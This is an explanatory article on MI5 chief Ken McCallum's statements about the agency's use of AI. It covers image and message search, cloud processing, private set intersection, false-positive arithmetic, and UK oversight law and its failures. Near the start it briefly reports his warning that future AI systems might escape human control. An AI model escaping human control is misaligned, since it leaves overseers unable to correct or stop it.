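# Ken McCallum on MI5's own use of AI and data analysis

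## Ken McCallum and MI5's growing volume of data

Sir Ken McCallum has been Director General of MI5 since April 2020. MI5, formally the Security Service, is the United Kingdom's domestic security and counter-intelligence agency, and it investigates terrorism, espionage and other covert threats. Since his first year in the post, McCallum has spoken publicly about artificial intelligence (AI). He has said that it helps MI5 find what matters in the material it collects, but he has also warned that terrorists and hostile governments exploit it and that future AI systems might escape human control. He supports MI5's use of AI because the agency holds more leads, and more data about each of them, than its people can follow up.

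### MI5 and its sister agencies

MI5, MI6 and GCHQ are British intelligence agencies. MI6 (the Secret Intelligence Service) gathers secret intelligence and runs operations overseas, while GCHQ (the Government Communications Headquarters) monitors communications such as phone calls and emails. The World Economic Forum (2018) describes MI5 as dealing with matters at home. In practice, the agencies work on many of the same cases, and McCallum has said that all three operate abroad against terrorist groups that target Britain. When he talks about what "my teams" do with AI, however, he speaks only for MI5.

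Much of MI5's material comes from close surveillance of particular people. Its officers plant microphones and cameras under warrant, meet covert informants and, after an arrest, search the suspect's phones and computers. The Director General is responsible for MI5's operations and efficiency. He must also make sure it obtains and releases information only as its statutory duties allow, and that its methods are proportionate to the threat.

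McCallum had experience of both the human and technical sides of this work before he became Director General. He has a mathematics degree from the University of Glasgow. According to his official biography, *Director General of the Security Service (MI5) Ken McCallum*, he spent his first ten years at MI5 on terrorism related to Northern Ireland, then held senior posts against Islamist terrorism. He led MI5's early cyber security work and expanded its dealings with private companies, and in 2012 he took charge of all counter-terrorism investigations for the London Olympics. He became Deputy Director General in 2017, with responsibility for all operational and investigative work. According to the BBC's *New MI5 chief says UK facing 'nasty mix' of threats* (2020), he had also spent part of his time since 2018 on new technology and AI. The official biography does not list that work, and the BBC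 did not say what it involved.

### Choosing among fragments

McCallum described the selection problem most plainly in a July 2021 speech, which MI5 published as *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update 2021* (2021). He said that his teams pick up fragments of information every week and have to judge which point towards real risk. Most usually do not, and some are misleading or exaggerated. Others accurately record terrorists talking about an attack, but the talk will "forever remain aspirational".

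Those accurate fragments are harder to assess. An officer can often expose a false report by checking it against other sources. Checking helps much less with a true report of a conversation, because the officer needs to know whether the speakers will act, and they may not have decided yet. McCallum also said that each decision to investigate one lead is in effect a decision to leave others alone.

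In his November 2022 speech, printed in MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum gives annual threat update* (2022), McCallum spoke of choosing what to pursue among "hundreds of fragmentary leads" to possible terrorist activity. He then turned to the choice between whole areas of work, such as how to weigh the search for teenagers radicalised in extreme right-wing spaces online against the protection of military secrets from Russian hackers. A sorting tool might help MI5 rank terrorism leads, but McCallum and ministers must still judge how much espionage is worth tolerating to catch one more would-be attacker.

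A made-up example shows how sorting leads, or triage, helps and what its limits are. Suppose that 1,000 leads arrive in a month, ten of them concern real plots, and officers have time to examine 100. If they choose at random, they will find one real plot on average. If a tool ranks the leads well enough to put eight of the ten real ones in the first 100, they will find eight. The other 92 leads they examine will still come to nothing, and they will miss two real plots. If the number of misleading leads then doubles while the tool stays the same, more false leads will score highly and push some of the real ones out of the first 100. Collecting more data therefore helps only if it also improves the ranking.

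Changes in terrorism have made the ranking harder. In his first public address as Director General, in October 2020, McCallum said that tens of thousands of people in Britain were committed to Islamist extremist ideology and that MI5 had to scan continually for the few who might be moving towards an attack. HSToday reported his warning that having someone "on our radar" did not mean watching that person closely in real time. More attackers were choosing basic methods that need little preparation, which left MI5 fewer clues and less time to find them. By 2025 he was saying that investigations mostly concerned individuals and small groups rather than the larger networks MI5 had once faced. Members of a network have to talk to one another, which gives MI5 chances to notice them that it may not get with someone who plans alone.

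A wrong choice can have very serious consequences. After the 2017 Manchester bombing, MI5 faced public criticism that it should have done more to prevent the attack, and two in-depth reviews followed. McCallum has said repeatedly that no system will stop every plot. He says he aims to improve the odds of stopping them, and he presents technology as one way to do that.

Encryption can make some of this data unreadable. In the 2021 speech McCallum attacked Facebook's plans for end-to-end encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. He wanted technology companies to be able to hand over a suspect's messages when a Secretary of State and an independent judge had signed a warrant. Will Cathcart, the head of WhatsApp, had called the government's objections "Orwellian", and McCallum answered that he was asking for something much narrower than Cathcart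 implied. The dispute matters for AI because software cannot search the text of messages MI5 cannot decrypt, although records of who contacted whom may still be available.

### What the caseload figures count

McCallum's figures show the pressure growing fastest in work on state threats, which are covert hostile acts by or for a foreign government, such as espionage, sabotage or planned violence. The figures come from different years and count different things, so they do not form a single series.

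McCallum gave a threat update on 8 October 2024, in a speech that Thompson (2024) called rare in *MI5 ‘alive’ to risk Middle East tensions pose to terror threat*. It was the first yearly threat update since 2022, according to The Week's *What are the main security threats facing the UK?* The number of MI5's state threat investigations had risen by 48% in a year, according to the summary by techUK, the British technology industry's trade body, in *MI5 Director General gives latest threat update* (2024).

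A year later, McCallum reported a 35% increase in the number of individuals under investigation for involvement in state threat activity, according to the full text in Hull & Humber Chamber of Commerce's *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025). Because this figure counts people rather than investigations, and one investigation can cover several people, it can't be multiplied with the previous year's percentage to show that the work doubled in two years. McCallum also didn't give the number of people behind the 35%.

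In October 2026, McCallum said, "Over the last decade, our state threats caseload has quadrupled" (quoted in CNN's *UK in ‘new era of national security’ as AI supercharges rising threats*, 2026). Khanna (2026), in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, reported this as a fourfold increase in threats from hostile states, which is a larger claim. A caseload can grow because there are more threats, but also because an agency moves staff to the subject or Parliament creates new offences, as it did in the National Security Act 2023.

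Fourfold growth over ten years is about 15% a year. If "caseload" means roughly the same as the number of investigations, the 48% rise reported in 2024 was about three times the average pace, and much of the growth is recent. That would fit what McCallum has said about Russia. After European governments expelled hundreds of its intelligence officers, Russia began to recruit criminals and other proxies online, often paying them in cryptocurrency. A proxy could be almost anyone with a phone and a need for money, so MI5 has to search a far larger population than the short list of embassy staff that includes officers under diplomatic cover.

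MI5's terrorism work has not shrunk as its work on state threats has grown. McCallum said in 2025 that MI5 was running near-record volumes of terrorism investigations, and in 2026 that its terrorism and state threats missions were roughly equal in scale. Extra resources did not cover the whole increase. In December 2024, *MI5 forced to 'pare back' counter-terrorism work due to rogue states* (2024) reported on a recording, obtained by *The Times*, in which he talked about "finite" resources and "uncomfortable choices" over where to cut back. Near-record investigations and a pared-back effort suggest that officers have less time for each terrorism case. Narrower cases may explain part of that, and faster handling of data might explain some more, though it is not possible to tell from McCallum's figures how much.

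The figures count the cases and people MI5 is dealing with, not the amount of data it has to handle. The BBC reported in 2020 that a single arrest can yield several devices, often holding terabytes between them. If the number of cases rises and each case also brings more material, the total amount of data grows faster than either.

### His statements on AI and data, 2020 to 2026

McCallum's main statements on MI5's own use of AI and data are these:

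- 14 October 2020: he told journalists that "AI has massive applicability for our business", and the BBC reported uses in seized devices, translation and CCTV.
- 14 July 2021: he said that the new Counter Terrorism Operations Centre, which puts MI5, the police and other agencies in one building, would bring together "new data flows" and new technology.
- 16 November 2022: he described a constant push to improve how MI5 obtains and analyses data, and named the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, as a partner.
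- 8 October 2024: he said that MI5 used AI lawfully and ethically to detect threats in "an avalanche of information", and that cloud technology gave it faster access to insights, in techUK's summary.
- 16 October 2025: he said that his teams already used AI "ethically and responsibly" across their investigations, and gave the searching of images and messages as examples.
- 13 October 2026: he announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre housed in MI5, and Khanna reported joint work between the intelligence agencies and the government's AI Security Institute to keep an edge over people who misuse AI.

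He also lectured on mathematics at MI5 at the University of Glasgow in June 2023, and this account does not draw on that lecture.

In 2021 and 2022 McCallum talked mostly about MI5 building a shared centre, improving its analysis and finding new partners. By 2024 he was describing AI as something his officers used, and in 2025 he said what they used it for. MI5 may have used AI before 2024, however. The BBC's 2020 report describes both what AI does and what it will do, without making clear which of its examples were in use then.

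McCallum said the most about staff in his 2022 speech. He said that improving the use of data meant "valuing data scientists and engineers just as we do agent runners and investigators". Agent runners recruit and handle covert informants, which is about as traditional as intelligence work gets. McCallum, who did that work himself for years, was telling potential recruits with technical skills that they would not be support staff. He was describing their standing, however, and gave no figures for posts, pay or budget.

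He has looked outside MI5 for some of that skill since the beginning. In 2020 he spoke of "opening up new partnerships" and of expertise from well beyond the traditional security world. According to techUK's summary of his 2024 speech, he said that advanced privacy-enhancing techniques let MI5 join up with the private sector without either side sharing more than it needs to. The summary does not name a technique. One standard method, private set intersection, lets two organisations find the entries that appear on both their lists while each keeps the rest of its list hidden. MI5 could in principle use something like it to learn whether a company held records on a suspect without giving the company its list of suspects or copying the customer database.

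By 2026 McCallum had widened the idea into a "team of teams". In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Unpacking MI5’s Warning on a ‘New Era’ of Security Threats* (2026), extremism specialist Farah Pandith welcomed the phrase and took it to include AI companies and social media platforms. McCallum had criticised the same kinds of company over encryption five years earlier, so MI5 now needs help from an industry it has openly argued with about access to data.

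## Searching images, messages and seized devices

Most of the AI uses McCallum has described start with material that MI5 or the police already hold, such as a suspect's laptop or footage from a hidden camera. Officers have to find the few useful items in it, often quickly.

In October 2020 McCallum talked mainly about seized devices. Police can hold a terrorism suspect for up to 14 days before charging or releasing them. The BBC reported that investigators can end up racing to find evidence that will stand up in court, such as photographs of guns or of the flags of the banned group Islamic State, and that AI finds these far faster than people can. The BBC also mentioned using AI to translate large amounts of text and to review footage from covert cameras. A camera pointed at a door may record for hours before someone opens it, and AI can spare an officer from watching all that footage.

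McCallum gave two examples in October 2025, according to the Hull & Humber Chamber of Commerce's text of his speech. The first was searching collected images to "instantly spot the one with a gun in it", much like the example from five years earlier. The second was searching suspects' messages to "clock a buried phrase that reveals an assassination plot". Searching messages is harder because a plot may be hidden in ordinary words, while a gun is usually visible in a photograph.

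The amount of material can be very large. McCallum said in the same speech that there had been 232 terrorism arrests in the previous year. If each produced four devices, officers would have more than 900 to search. State threat cases add more. CNN reported that in October 2026 he spoke of more than 50 arrests over plots linked to Iran. Looking at a million images for one second each would take a person more than eleven and a half days without sleep, most of the 14-day limit.

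### How software ranks images

MI5 does not disclose how its systems work. Engineers have described the standard techniques for these jobs in detail, but MI5's systems may differ from them.

Engineers build an image classifier using thousands of pictures that people have labelled "gun" or "no gun". A computer stores each picture as a grid of numbers for the colour and brightness of each pixel. The classifier multiplies and adds these numbers in many layers to produce a score between 0 and 1. At first the scores are no better than guesses. After each batch of pictures, a training program measures how far the scores were from the labels and adjusts the multipliers slightly to reduce the error. After many rounds, pictures with barrels, grips and triggers get high scores.

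A 2020 study for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, uses photographs of fruit to explain this method, which is called supervised learning (Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security*). The classifier has learned something useful if it can name the fruit in photographs it was not trained on. A gun classifier needs to pass the same test, but one trained on clear catalogue pictures may do badly on a suspect's phone, where the gun is blurred or half under a pillow, and where there may also be toy guns and screenshots from video games.

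Once the classifier is ready, the software scores every image on the device and ranks them by score, and an officer reviews them from the top. The officer's team may set a cut-off and ignore everything below it. A lower cut-off finds more guns but also more objects mistaken for guns, such as power drills and umbrellas. The right cut-off depends on what the officer is trying to show. One clear photograph may be enough to support a charge, and then the officer can stop. But an officer who wants to show that a suspect never had a gun has to consider every image below the cut-off.

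Footage from the camera on the door is easier to analyse. Software can compare each frame with the one before and mark the times when a large part of the picture changes. Babuta and colleagues describe more ambitious tools that pick out key frames to make a short summary of a long video. One project for the US military was meant to alert operators to events such as someone planting a bomb on a road.

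### How software searches messages

A keyword search is fast and predictable, but it finds only exact words, and people planning a killing seldom type "assassinate". They might ask whether their target is home alone on Fridays, or refer to him by a nickname.

A search by meaning can find some of these messages. The software first cuts the conversation into short passages, and a language model turns each one into a list of several hundred numbers, known as an embedding. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The officer then types a description, such as "finding out when someone is alone", and the model turns that into a list as well. To compare the description *q* with a message *m*, the software usually calculates their cosine similarity:

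similarity = (*q* · *m*) / (|*q*| × |*m*|)

The top line multiplies each number in one list by the number in the same position in the other, then adds up the results. The bottom line corrects for the overall size of the numbers. The answer lies between −1 and 1, and a higher one suggests a closer meaning. The software sorts the messages by this figure, and the officer reads the top ones together with the messages around them, because a message about a man being alone on Fridays may be an innocent remark about someone's grandfather.

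This kind of search can also miss code words that suspects have agreed face to face. If "cake" means explosives, the search will score "I'll bring the cake" as a message about cake. An informant might reveal the code, or an officer might notice that the suspects have no birthday to celebrate.

A large language model can also read a whole conversation and answer questions about it. It may connect hints that are weeks apart, which a comparison of single passages would miss. But it can misreport what someone wrote, so an officer needs to check the original messages before acting on its answer. McCallum did not say which method found his "buried phrase", and even a keyword search would fit his description.

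Translation adds another stage at which a phrase can get lost. If the software translates 90% of the important phrases well enough for a search to recognise them, and the search finds 90% of those, each tool looks good on its own, but the officer will see only 81% of the important phrases.

### Cloud computing and matching lists with companies

Cloud technology, which McCallum mentioned in 2024 according to techUK's summary, can speed up this kind of search by spreading the job across many machines in large data centres. If one machine can score 50 images a second, it will take about five and a half hours to score a million, and a hundred such machines will take a little over three minutes. The ranking will be no more accurate, but officers can start work on it much sooner.

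He also mentioned privacy-enhancing techniques for work with companies. Private set intersection, which finds the entries that two lists share, is one such technique. Suppose that MI5 has the phone numbers of 500 suspects and wants to know which of them are customers of a certain company. A common version works like this:

1. Both sides use the same public formula to turn each phone number into a very large number, *h*.
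2. MI5 picks a secret number *a*, raises each of its values to that power and sends the results to the company. The arithmetic makes powers easy to calculate and extremely hard to undo, so the company can't work out the phone numbers.
3. The company picks its own secret number *b*. It raises MI5's values to that power and returns them in the same order. It also sends a value for each of its customers, raised to the power *b*.
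4. MI5 raises the customers' values to the power *a* and looks for matches. A phone number on both lists gives the same result, because (*h*^*a*)^*b* equals (*h*^*b*)^*a*.

MI5 learns which of its suspects are customers and roughly how many customers the company has. The company learns that MI5 asked about 500 numbers, but not which ones. The secret powers are necessary because there are few enough possible phone numbers to try them all. If the two sides exchanged only the values from step 1, either could run every possible number through the formula and work out the other's list.

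The technique finds only exact matches, so it will miss a suspect who gave the company a different number. It can show that someone already on MI5's list is a customer, but it does not detect suspicious behaviour, so MI5 must have had other grounds for listing them.

### False positives among images and people

In an invented example, seized devices hold 1,000,000 images, 200 of which show a gun. A good classifier finds 95% of the gun images and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

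It therefore finds 190 of the 200 and misses ten. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,800 images, or 9,998, which brings the total flagged to 10,188. Fewer than 2 in 100 of these flags are correct, but the tool is still very useful because officers need to look at only about 1% of the images. At five seconds an image, that would take one person about 14 hours, whereas looking at everything would take 58 days without a break.

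The share of flags that are correct depends on three things: the share of items that are real targets (*p*), the share of those that the tool finds (*d*) and the share of the other items that it wrongly flags (*f*):

correct share = *dp* / (*dp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

When targets are rare, the false-positive rate *f* matters most. If the tool found all 200 guns instead of 190, the share of its flags that were correct would still be only about 2%. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of the other images instead of 1%, that share would rise to 16%.

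Now suppose a tool with the original error rates searches 1,000,000 people, ten of whom are future attackers. On average it will find nine or ten of them and also flag about 10,000 people who are not planning anything, so only about one flag in 1,050 will be correct.

| What the tool searches | Real targets | Targets found | False positives | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 images | 200 | 190 | 9,998 | about 1 in 54 |
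| 1,000,000 people | 10 | 9.5 on average | about 10,000 | about 1 in 1,050 |
| 3,000 existing suspects | 10 | 9.5 on average | about 30 | about 1 in 4 |

The two searches of a million produce almost the same number of false positives, but mistakes about people are far more serious. An officer can see in seconds that a picture shows a drill and not a gun. If a first check on a person took one officer one day, 10,000 of them would take about 45 years of one officer's working time, and the officer might still not know at the end of a check whether the person was a threat. The checks would also intrude on the lives of thousands of innocent people.

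The last row of the table shows why it helps to start with people already under suspicion. The tool is the same, but attackers are much more common among them. But the figure of one in four is probably too hopeful. Suspects resemble attackers more than members of the public do, so a real tool would wrongly flag a larger share of them.

### Predicting what a person will do

The RUSI study, which GCHQ commissioned, reached a similar view of prediction in April 2020. Its findings come mainly from confidential interviews and focus groups with people in the national security community. The authors also left out or edited some sensitive content after consulting their partners, although they say this did not affect their findings. Outsiders therefore can't check much of the evidence.

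Babuta and colleagues concluded that none of the uses of AI they identified could replace human judgement, and that systems for predicting individual behaviour would probably be of limited value in assessing threats. Terrorist attacks are rare, they noted, so a system has few past cases to learn from, and the attackers differ widely in background, motive and behaviour. They also cited a project in which many research teams used rich data and machine learning to try to predict how people's lives would turn out. The best predictions were only slightly better than those of a simple model.

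Since the 1950s, researchers in many fields have found that statistical forecasts usually beat the unstructured judgement of experts. Babuta and colleagues accepted this but argued that forecasts that are accurate on average across many cases can mislead when someone has to judge one person. They also pointed to research on violent offenders in which methods that allowed some professional judgement did better than statistics alone.

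Some people closer to MI5's work were more hopeful about prediction. After the terrorist attacks of 2017, a joint review by MI5 and the police called for a "step change" in their use of data, including to detect worrying activity by people they did not yet know about. David Anderson, the barrister who independently assessed that work, wrote in 2019 that behavioural analytics was "here to stay" and might uncover new leads. He had in mind signs such as attempts to get a firearm, as well as vaguer ones such as personal frustrations, which he thought might be useful for people already under suspicion. Far fewer harmless people try to get a firearm than feel frustrated, so attempts to get one should produce fewer false positives.

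For most purposes, Babuta and colleagues preferred what they called augmented intelligence, in which software gathers information from several sources and flags important items for a person to review. They thought this was likely to make the analysis of individual suspects more efficient, but warned that software might screen out a detail that mattered in one case because it had not mattered in past ones. In an interview that the study quotes, McCallum's predecessor at MI5, Andrew Parker, said he wanted AI to help make sense of the data on thousands of people in close to real time, but that technology would "never tell us what is going on in people's heads".

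The study's example of rapid progress in language software, GPT-2, is now out of date. OpenAI announced it in February 2019, and today's models can do far more with a long set of messages. That progress strengthens the case for using AI to search and translate more than the case for using it to predict, because a better model still has few attackers to learn from and can't find a sign of intent that isn't in the data. McCallum's examples fit the advice to flag items for review. In them, the software finds a picture or a phrase in material that MI5 has collected, and doesn't forecast who will become violent.

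### "More effective and more efficient"

McCallum said in 2025 that AI tools were making MI5 "more effective and more efficient in our core work". MI5 becomes more efficient if it gets the same results with less effort, and more effective if it finds or stops more threats. A tool that saves officers a week on each phone does not make MI5 more effective if they spend that week on leads that don't help them find or stop threats.

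McCallum supported the claim with the examples of the gun and the buried phrase but gave no figures for time saved or threats found. He also did not say which assassination plot he meant, or whether officers would have found the phrase without AI. Insurance Journal (2025) reported his claim that AI made the work of the security services more effective, and Counter Terror Business' *MI5 director general gives annual threat update* (2025) repeated the two examples. Neither article includes separate evidence that the tools work.

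MI5 has plausibly become more efficient, because sorting a million images by hand is so slow that even a mediocre classifier should save a lot of time. The case that it has become more effective is weaker, and the number of plots stopped does not settle it. According to techUK's summary, McCallum said in October 2024 that MI5 and the police had disrupted 43 late-stage attack plots since 2017. A year later he gave a figure of 19 since the start of 2020. If both figures count the same kind of plot, at least 24 came before 2020, or about eight a year, compared with just over three a year afterwards. The drop does not show that AI made MI5 worse, because there may have been fewer plots, or MI5 may have stopped more of them before they reached a late stage.

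Money and staff also make it hard to credit AI. The BBC's *MI5 operating in new era of terror and state threats, says chief* noted that MI5 and the police had been even more stretched at times, such as in the mid-2000s. It suggested that their ability to respond now might be due more to increased resources and better use of them than to any fall in the number of plots. AI could be part of that better use, but so could a new building or a change in how teams share work.

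MI5 could test the tools on old cases in which officers have already searched all the material. It would give copies of the same devices to two groups of officers who did not know the cases, and choose at random which group had the tool. It could compare how long each group took to find the first important item, how many important items it found and how often it followed a false lead. To see whether a tool also helped in live work, MI5 could introduce it in some teams a few months before others and compare the time from seizing a device to finding usable evidence.

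Missed items are the hardest to measure. In the invented example, the tool leaves 989,812 images unflagged, and ten of them show guns. If officers checked a random 10,000 of the unflagged images, they would most likely find no guns and might wrongly conclude that the tool had missed nothing. A better test would be to hide some known gun pictures in test copies of the devices and count how many the tool finds. Those pictures would need to resemble the ones suspects really take, or the test would make the tool look better than it is.

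MI5 has good reason to keep the details of such tests secret, because suspects could learn from them what its tools miss. But it could publish the average time saved without naming a case or describing a tool, much as McCallum has published the rise in the number of people under investigation.

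## The law and oversight behind "ethically and responsibly"

McCallum has given only short assurances about MI5's own use of AI. His words were "lawfully and ethically" in 2024, according to techUK's summary, and "ethically and responsibly" in 2025, according to the text from the Hull & Humber Chamber of Commerce. In 2025 he went straight on to his examples of image and message searches without explaining what either word required of his officers.

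"Lawfully" is the easiest of these words to check, because Parliament has written the rules and judges can rule on breaches. "Ethically" also covers choices that the law leaves to MI5. For example, a translation tool might make more mistakes in Somali than in French, leading officers to wrongly suspect Somali speakers more often. A warrant to read the messages would not normally limit that gap.

McCallum has said more about oversight when discussing subjects other than AI. In his 2021 speech, published by MI5, he described warrants while arguing against Facebook's encryption plans. In 2025 he returned to accountability a few paragraphs after his remarks on AI, but he introduced that passage as about MI5's difficulties in the courts. The BBC reported that he meant false evidence MI5 had given to three courts. He did not say in that speech how anyone outside MI5 checks its use of AI.

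### Necessity, proportionality and the double lock

British law mostly controls how MI5 obtains, keeps and examines information, whatever software its officers use. The main statute is the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. To intercept a suspect's messages, MI5 needs a warrant that passes what officials call the double lock:

1. MI5 applies to a Secretary of State, usually the Home Secretary, and explains whom it wants to monitor and why.
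2. The Secretary of State decides whether the warrant is necessary for a purpose the Act allows, such as national security, and whether it is proportionate.
3. A Judicial Commissioner, who is a serving or former senior judge, reviews that decision. If the judge refuses, the Secretary of State can ask the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to decide.
4. In an urgent case the Secretary of State can issue the warrant first, but a judge must review it within three working days.

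*Pioneering a New National Security*, GCHQ's 2021 paper on AI ethics, sets two conditions for proportionality. The aim must not be achievable by less intrusive means, and the need to achieve it must outweigh the effect on people's privacy and other rights.

AI can either reduce or increase intrusion. Suppose an officer would need a week to read all 100,000 messages on one phone. With software that picks out the 200 most relevant messages on each phone, the same officer might get through 50 phones in that week. The officer would read only 10,000 messages, a tenth as many, but MI5 would have searched the phones of 50 people instead of one. In the 2020 RUSI study, some people thought that software reduced intrusion because officers saw less, while others thought the intrusion was the same whether a person or an algorithm processed the data.

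Approval under the double lock does not show how well a tool works. A judge usually approves an interception warrant before MI5 has the messages, so the judge can't know how many false positives a search of them will produce. Some of the material in McCallum's examples may never go through the double lock. Police who seize a phone after a terrorism arrest use their own powers of search, and an informant may hand over a photograph.

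The Data Protection Act 2018 restricts when the intelligence services can make decisions that significantly affect someone on the basis of automated processing alone, with exceptions that include one for national security. If an officer reviews each flag before MI5 acts on it, as McCallum's examples suggest, the rule has little effect. It would matter much more if officers approved the software's results without properly checking them.

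### Who checks MI5 afterwards

The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, oversees how MI5 uses its surveillance powers. His office, IPCO, inspects MI5's records and questions its staff, and a panel of technology experts advises IPCO. The Information Commissioner oversees data protection. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee examines the intelligence agencies' policy, spending, administration and operations, though the Prime Minister can keep sensitive material out of its published reports.

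People who think MI5 has treated them unlawfully can complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, but few have any way of knowing whether it has. For example, a suspect's friend whose holiday pictures went through a gun classifier would probably never find out. If a complaint fails, the Tribunal normally says only that it has made no determination in the person's favour, which doesn't tell them whether MI5 searched their data lawfully or held no data about them.

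The Tribunal sometimes finds against MI5. In July 2026 it awarded the journalist Vincent Kearney £20,000, according to Scottish Legal News' *Former BBC journalist awarded £20,000 over unlawful MI5 surveillance*. MI5 and the Police Service of Northern Ireland had unlawfully obtained his communications data, which shows who contacted whom and when, over several years. Computer Weekly's *MI5 and PSNI ordered to pay damages to BBC journalist Vincent Kearney* (2026) reports that the two bodies had tried several times to identify his confidential sources. Software can easily search such records, so it matters a great deal whether MI5 was entitled to obtain them.

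### GCHQ's rules for its own AI

GCHQ has made more specific public commitments than McCallum did in his speech. It assesses necessity and proportionality when it considers using operational data to train or test AI software, and again when it applies the software to operational data. GCHQ makes both assessments available for IPCO to audit.

Officers may have a good reason to search a suspect's phone for pictures of guns, but using the family photographs on that phone to train a classifier for future cases is harder to justify, particularly if pictures from a public collection would work as well. However, a classifier trained only on public pictures may do worse on real phones, and its mistakes can harm people too.

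GCHQ also promised to reduce bias in its systems and to use AI mainly to highlight information for analysts, who would make the decisions. Since 2014 it has had an Ethics Counsellor, a senior civil servant who advises staff and tells the board about concerns. The paper includes a remark by GCHQ's director that it is not enough for an action to be legal: "it must also be right to do something".

Much of this was still a plan in 2021, when GCHQ wrote that it was developing a system to govern AI and data ethics. GCHQ also described AI as able to handle only narrow problems with human support. That is no longer accurate, because models now work through long tasks as agents and choose many of the steps themselves. An analyst who sees only the final answer has less chance to notice a mistake in one of those steps.

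The commitments are also GCHQ's, not MI5's. McCallum said in 2025 that AI offered opportunities to MI5 "with GCHQ, MI6 and others", but he did not say whether MI5 followed the same framework. An auditor could ask GCHQ for the two assessments behind a particular tool, whereas the phrase "ethically and responsibly" specifies nothing an auditor could ask for.

### Bulk personal datasets and the lighter rules of 2024

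The 2016 Act has separate rules for bulk personal datasets, such as passport records, which contain information about many people, most of whom are of no interest to the intelligence services. If an informant knows only a plotter's first name, rough age and a city he recently flew from, officers might identify the plotter by comparing passport and travel records. The search works because the data covers nearly everyone, including people who have done nothing wrong.

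MI5 needs a warrant under the double lock to keep and examine such a dataset. A class warrant covers datasets of a certain kind, while a specific warrant covers a particular dataset, such as one that is unusual or especially sensitive. Officers may examine the data only for purposes listed in the warrant, and only when necessary and proportionate.

The Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024 created lighter rules for datasets in which people have low or no reasonable expectation of privacy. MI5 has to consider what kind of data it is, whether the people concerned made it public or agreed to its publication, whether an editor or professional controlled the publication, and how widely the data is already known and used.

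| | Rules for most bulk personal datasets | Rules for low or no expectation of privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorises it | A Secretary of State | The head of the agency, or someone acting for them |
| What a judge approves | Each warrant | A category of datasets, or a single dataset outside any approved category |
| How long it normally lasts | 12 months (six before the 2024 Act) | 12 months |

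Once a judge has approved a category of data, such as published news articles, MI5 can add a dataset in that category without asking a judge again.

Training AI was one of the reasons for the change. David Anderson, the barrister who had assessed MI5's work after the 2017 attacks, reviewed the proposal for the government in 2023. The agencies told him that the existing rules were too burdensome for public datasets, including ones they wanted for training machine-learning tools. For example, an online encyclopaedia could count as a bulk personal dataset because it names a very large number of people, most of no interest to MI5. Under the old rules, MI5 might have needed a minister's approval to keep a copy, even though anyone could download one. Anderson recommended a lighter regime for such datasets.

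Liberty, Privacy International and other campaigners objected that "low or no" expectation of privacy was too vague. People who post a photograph publicly may accept that strangers will see it but not expect an intelligence agency to store it with millions of others. The government replied that the new rules kept a role for judges and still required each dataset to be necessary and proportionate. Its case is good for encyclopaedias and newspapers but weaker for pictures from social media, because software that compares faces across a large collection can reveal where someone has been and with whom, which no single picture would.

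### The data MI5 held unlawfully

All these rules depend on MI5 knowing what data it has, and for several years it did not know this well enough. Liberty and Privacy International brought a case over one of MI5's computer systems, and in January 2023 the Tribunal ruled that MI5 had unlawfully held data there between late 2014 and April 2019 because it lacked proper safeguards for reviewing and deleting it. The Tribunal described very serious failings at a high level in MI5. These came before McCallum became Director General, although he was deputy head for about the last two years of that period.

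The double lock did not catch the problem. MI5 was slow to tell the Home Secretary and the Commissioner about it, and the Tribunal found that the Home Secretary kept approving warrants without making adequate enquiries. A judge reviewing a warrant also relies on what MI5 says about how it will store the material.

Liberty and Privacy International argued that MI5 had broken the safeguards the government used to defend its bulk powers in court. When the problem became public in 2019, the government said MI5 had taken immediate and substantial steps to fix it. The Tribunal declared that MI5 had acted unlawfully but did not cancel the warrants or order it to destroy the data. It took into account the damage that doing so could cause to national security.

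AI makes deletion more complicated. Software that searches messages by meaning stores a list of numbers for every passage, so when MI5 deletes a message it has to find and delete those numbers too. Removing a picture's effect from a trained classifier is harder, because each training picture slightly changes the classifier's multipliers and engineers can't simply undo the changes made by one picture. They may have to retrain the classifier without that picture, which they can do only if they have kept a record of which pictures they used.

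### False evidence in the Agent X case

The false evidence that McCallum alluded to in 2025 concerned an MI5 informant, not AI. The informant, known in court as X, was a right-wing extremist. The Straits Times' *UK spy agency MI5 will not face contempt case for misleading evidence* (2026) summarises the BBC's finding that he had abused two former partners and used his work for MI5 to terrorise one of them, known as Beth.

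In 2022 the Attorney General went to court to stop the BBC from identifying X. An MI5 witness said the agency had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its informants are. In fact, an MI5 media officer had told a BBC journalist that X was an informant. MI5 relied on the false account in the injunction case, Beth's claim at the Tribunal and a related judicial review.

After the BBC exposed this in *MI5 lied to courts to protect violent neo-Nazi spy*, McCallum said the use of agents was "governed by legislation and tightly overseen". In July 2025, however, the High Court concluded that MI5 had misled the Commissioner as well as the courts, according to a government statement in Parallel Parliament's *Provision of False Evidence by MI5* (2025). MI5 had also misled the special advocates, the security-cleared lawyers who represent a person's interests in hearings that the person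 can't attend. Two reviews had already cleared MI5 of deliberate wrongdoing, according to the BBC's *MI5 false evidence was a serious failing, Cooper says*, but the court found serious deficiencies in how the investigations were carried out and called for an independent one.

The experience of the Commissioner's inspectors bears most directly on AI. They had concluded during their own inspection that MI5 had departed from its policy, as IPCO's *Statement from the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office* later confirmed. MI5 told them otherwise. The inspectors had been right, but MI5's records were poor and they accepted its word. IPCO then rewrote its report, according to the BBC's *MI5 misled watchdog about neo-Nazi spy case*.

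In a statement of 17 March 2026, McCallum said that MI5 had settled Beth's claim without admitting liability (MI5, 2026). He apologised for relying on incorrect evidence and said that MI5's record keeping had fallen "well short" of professional standards. MI5 had begun a programme to improve its records and information management. The Centre for Women's Justice, which represents Beth, described the compensation as substantial in *IPCO report confirms 'serious failings' by MI5*.

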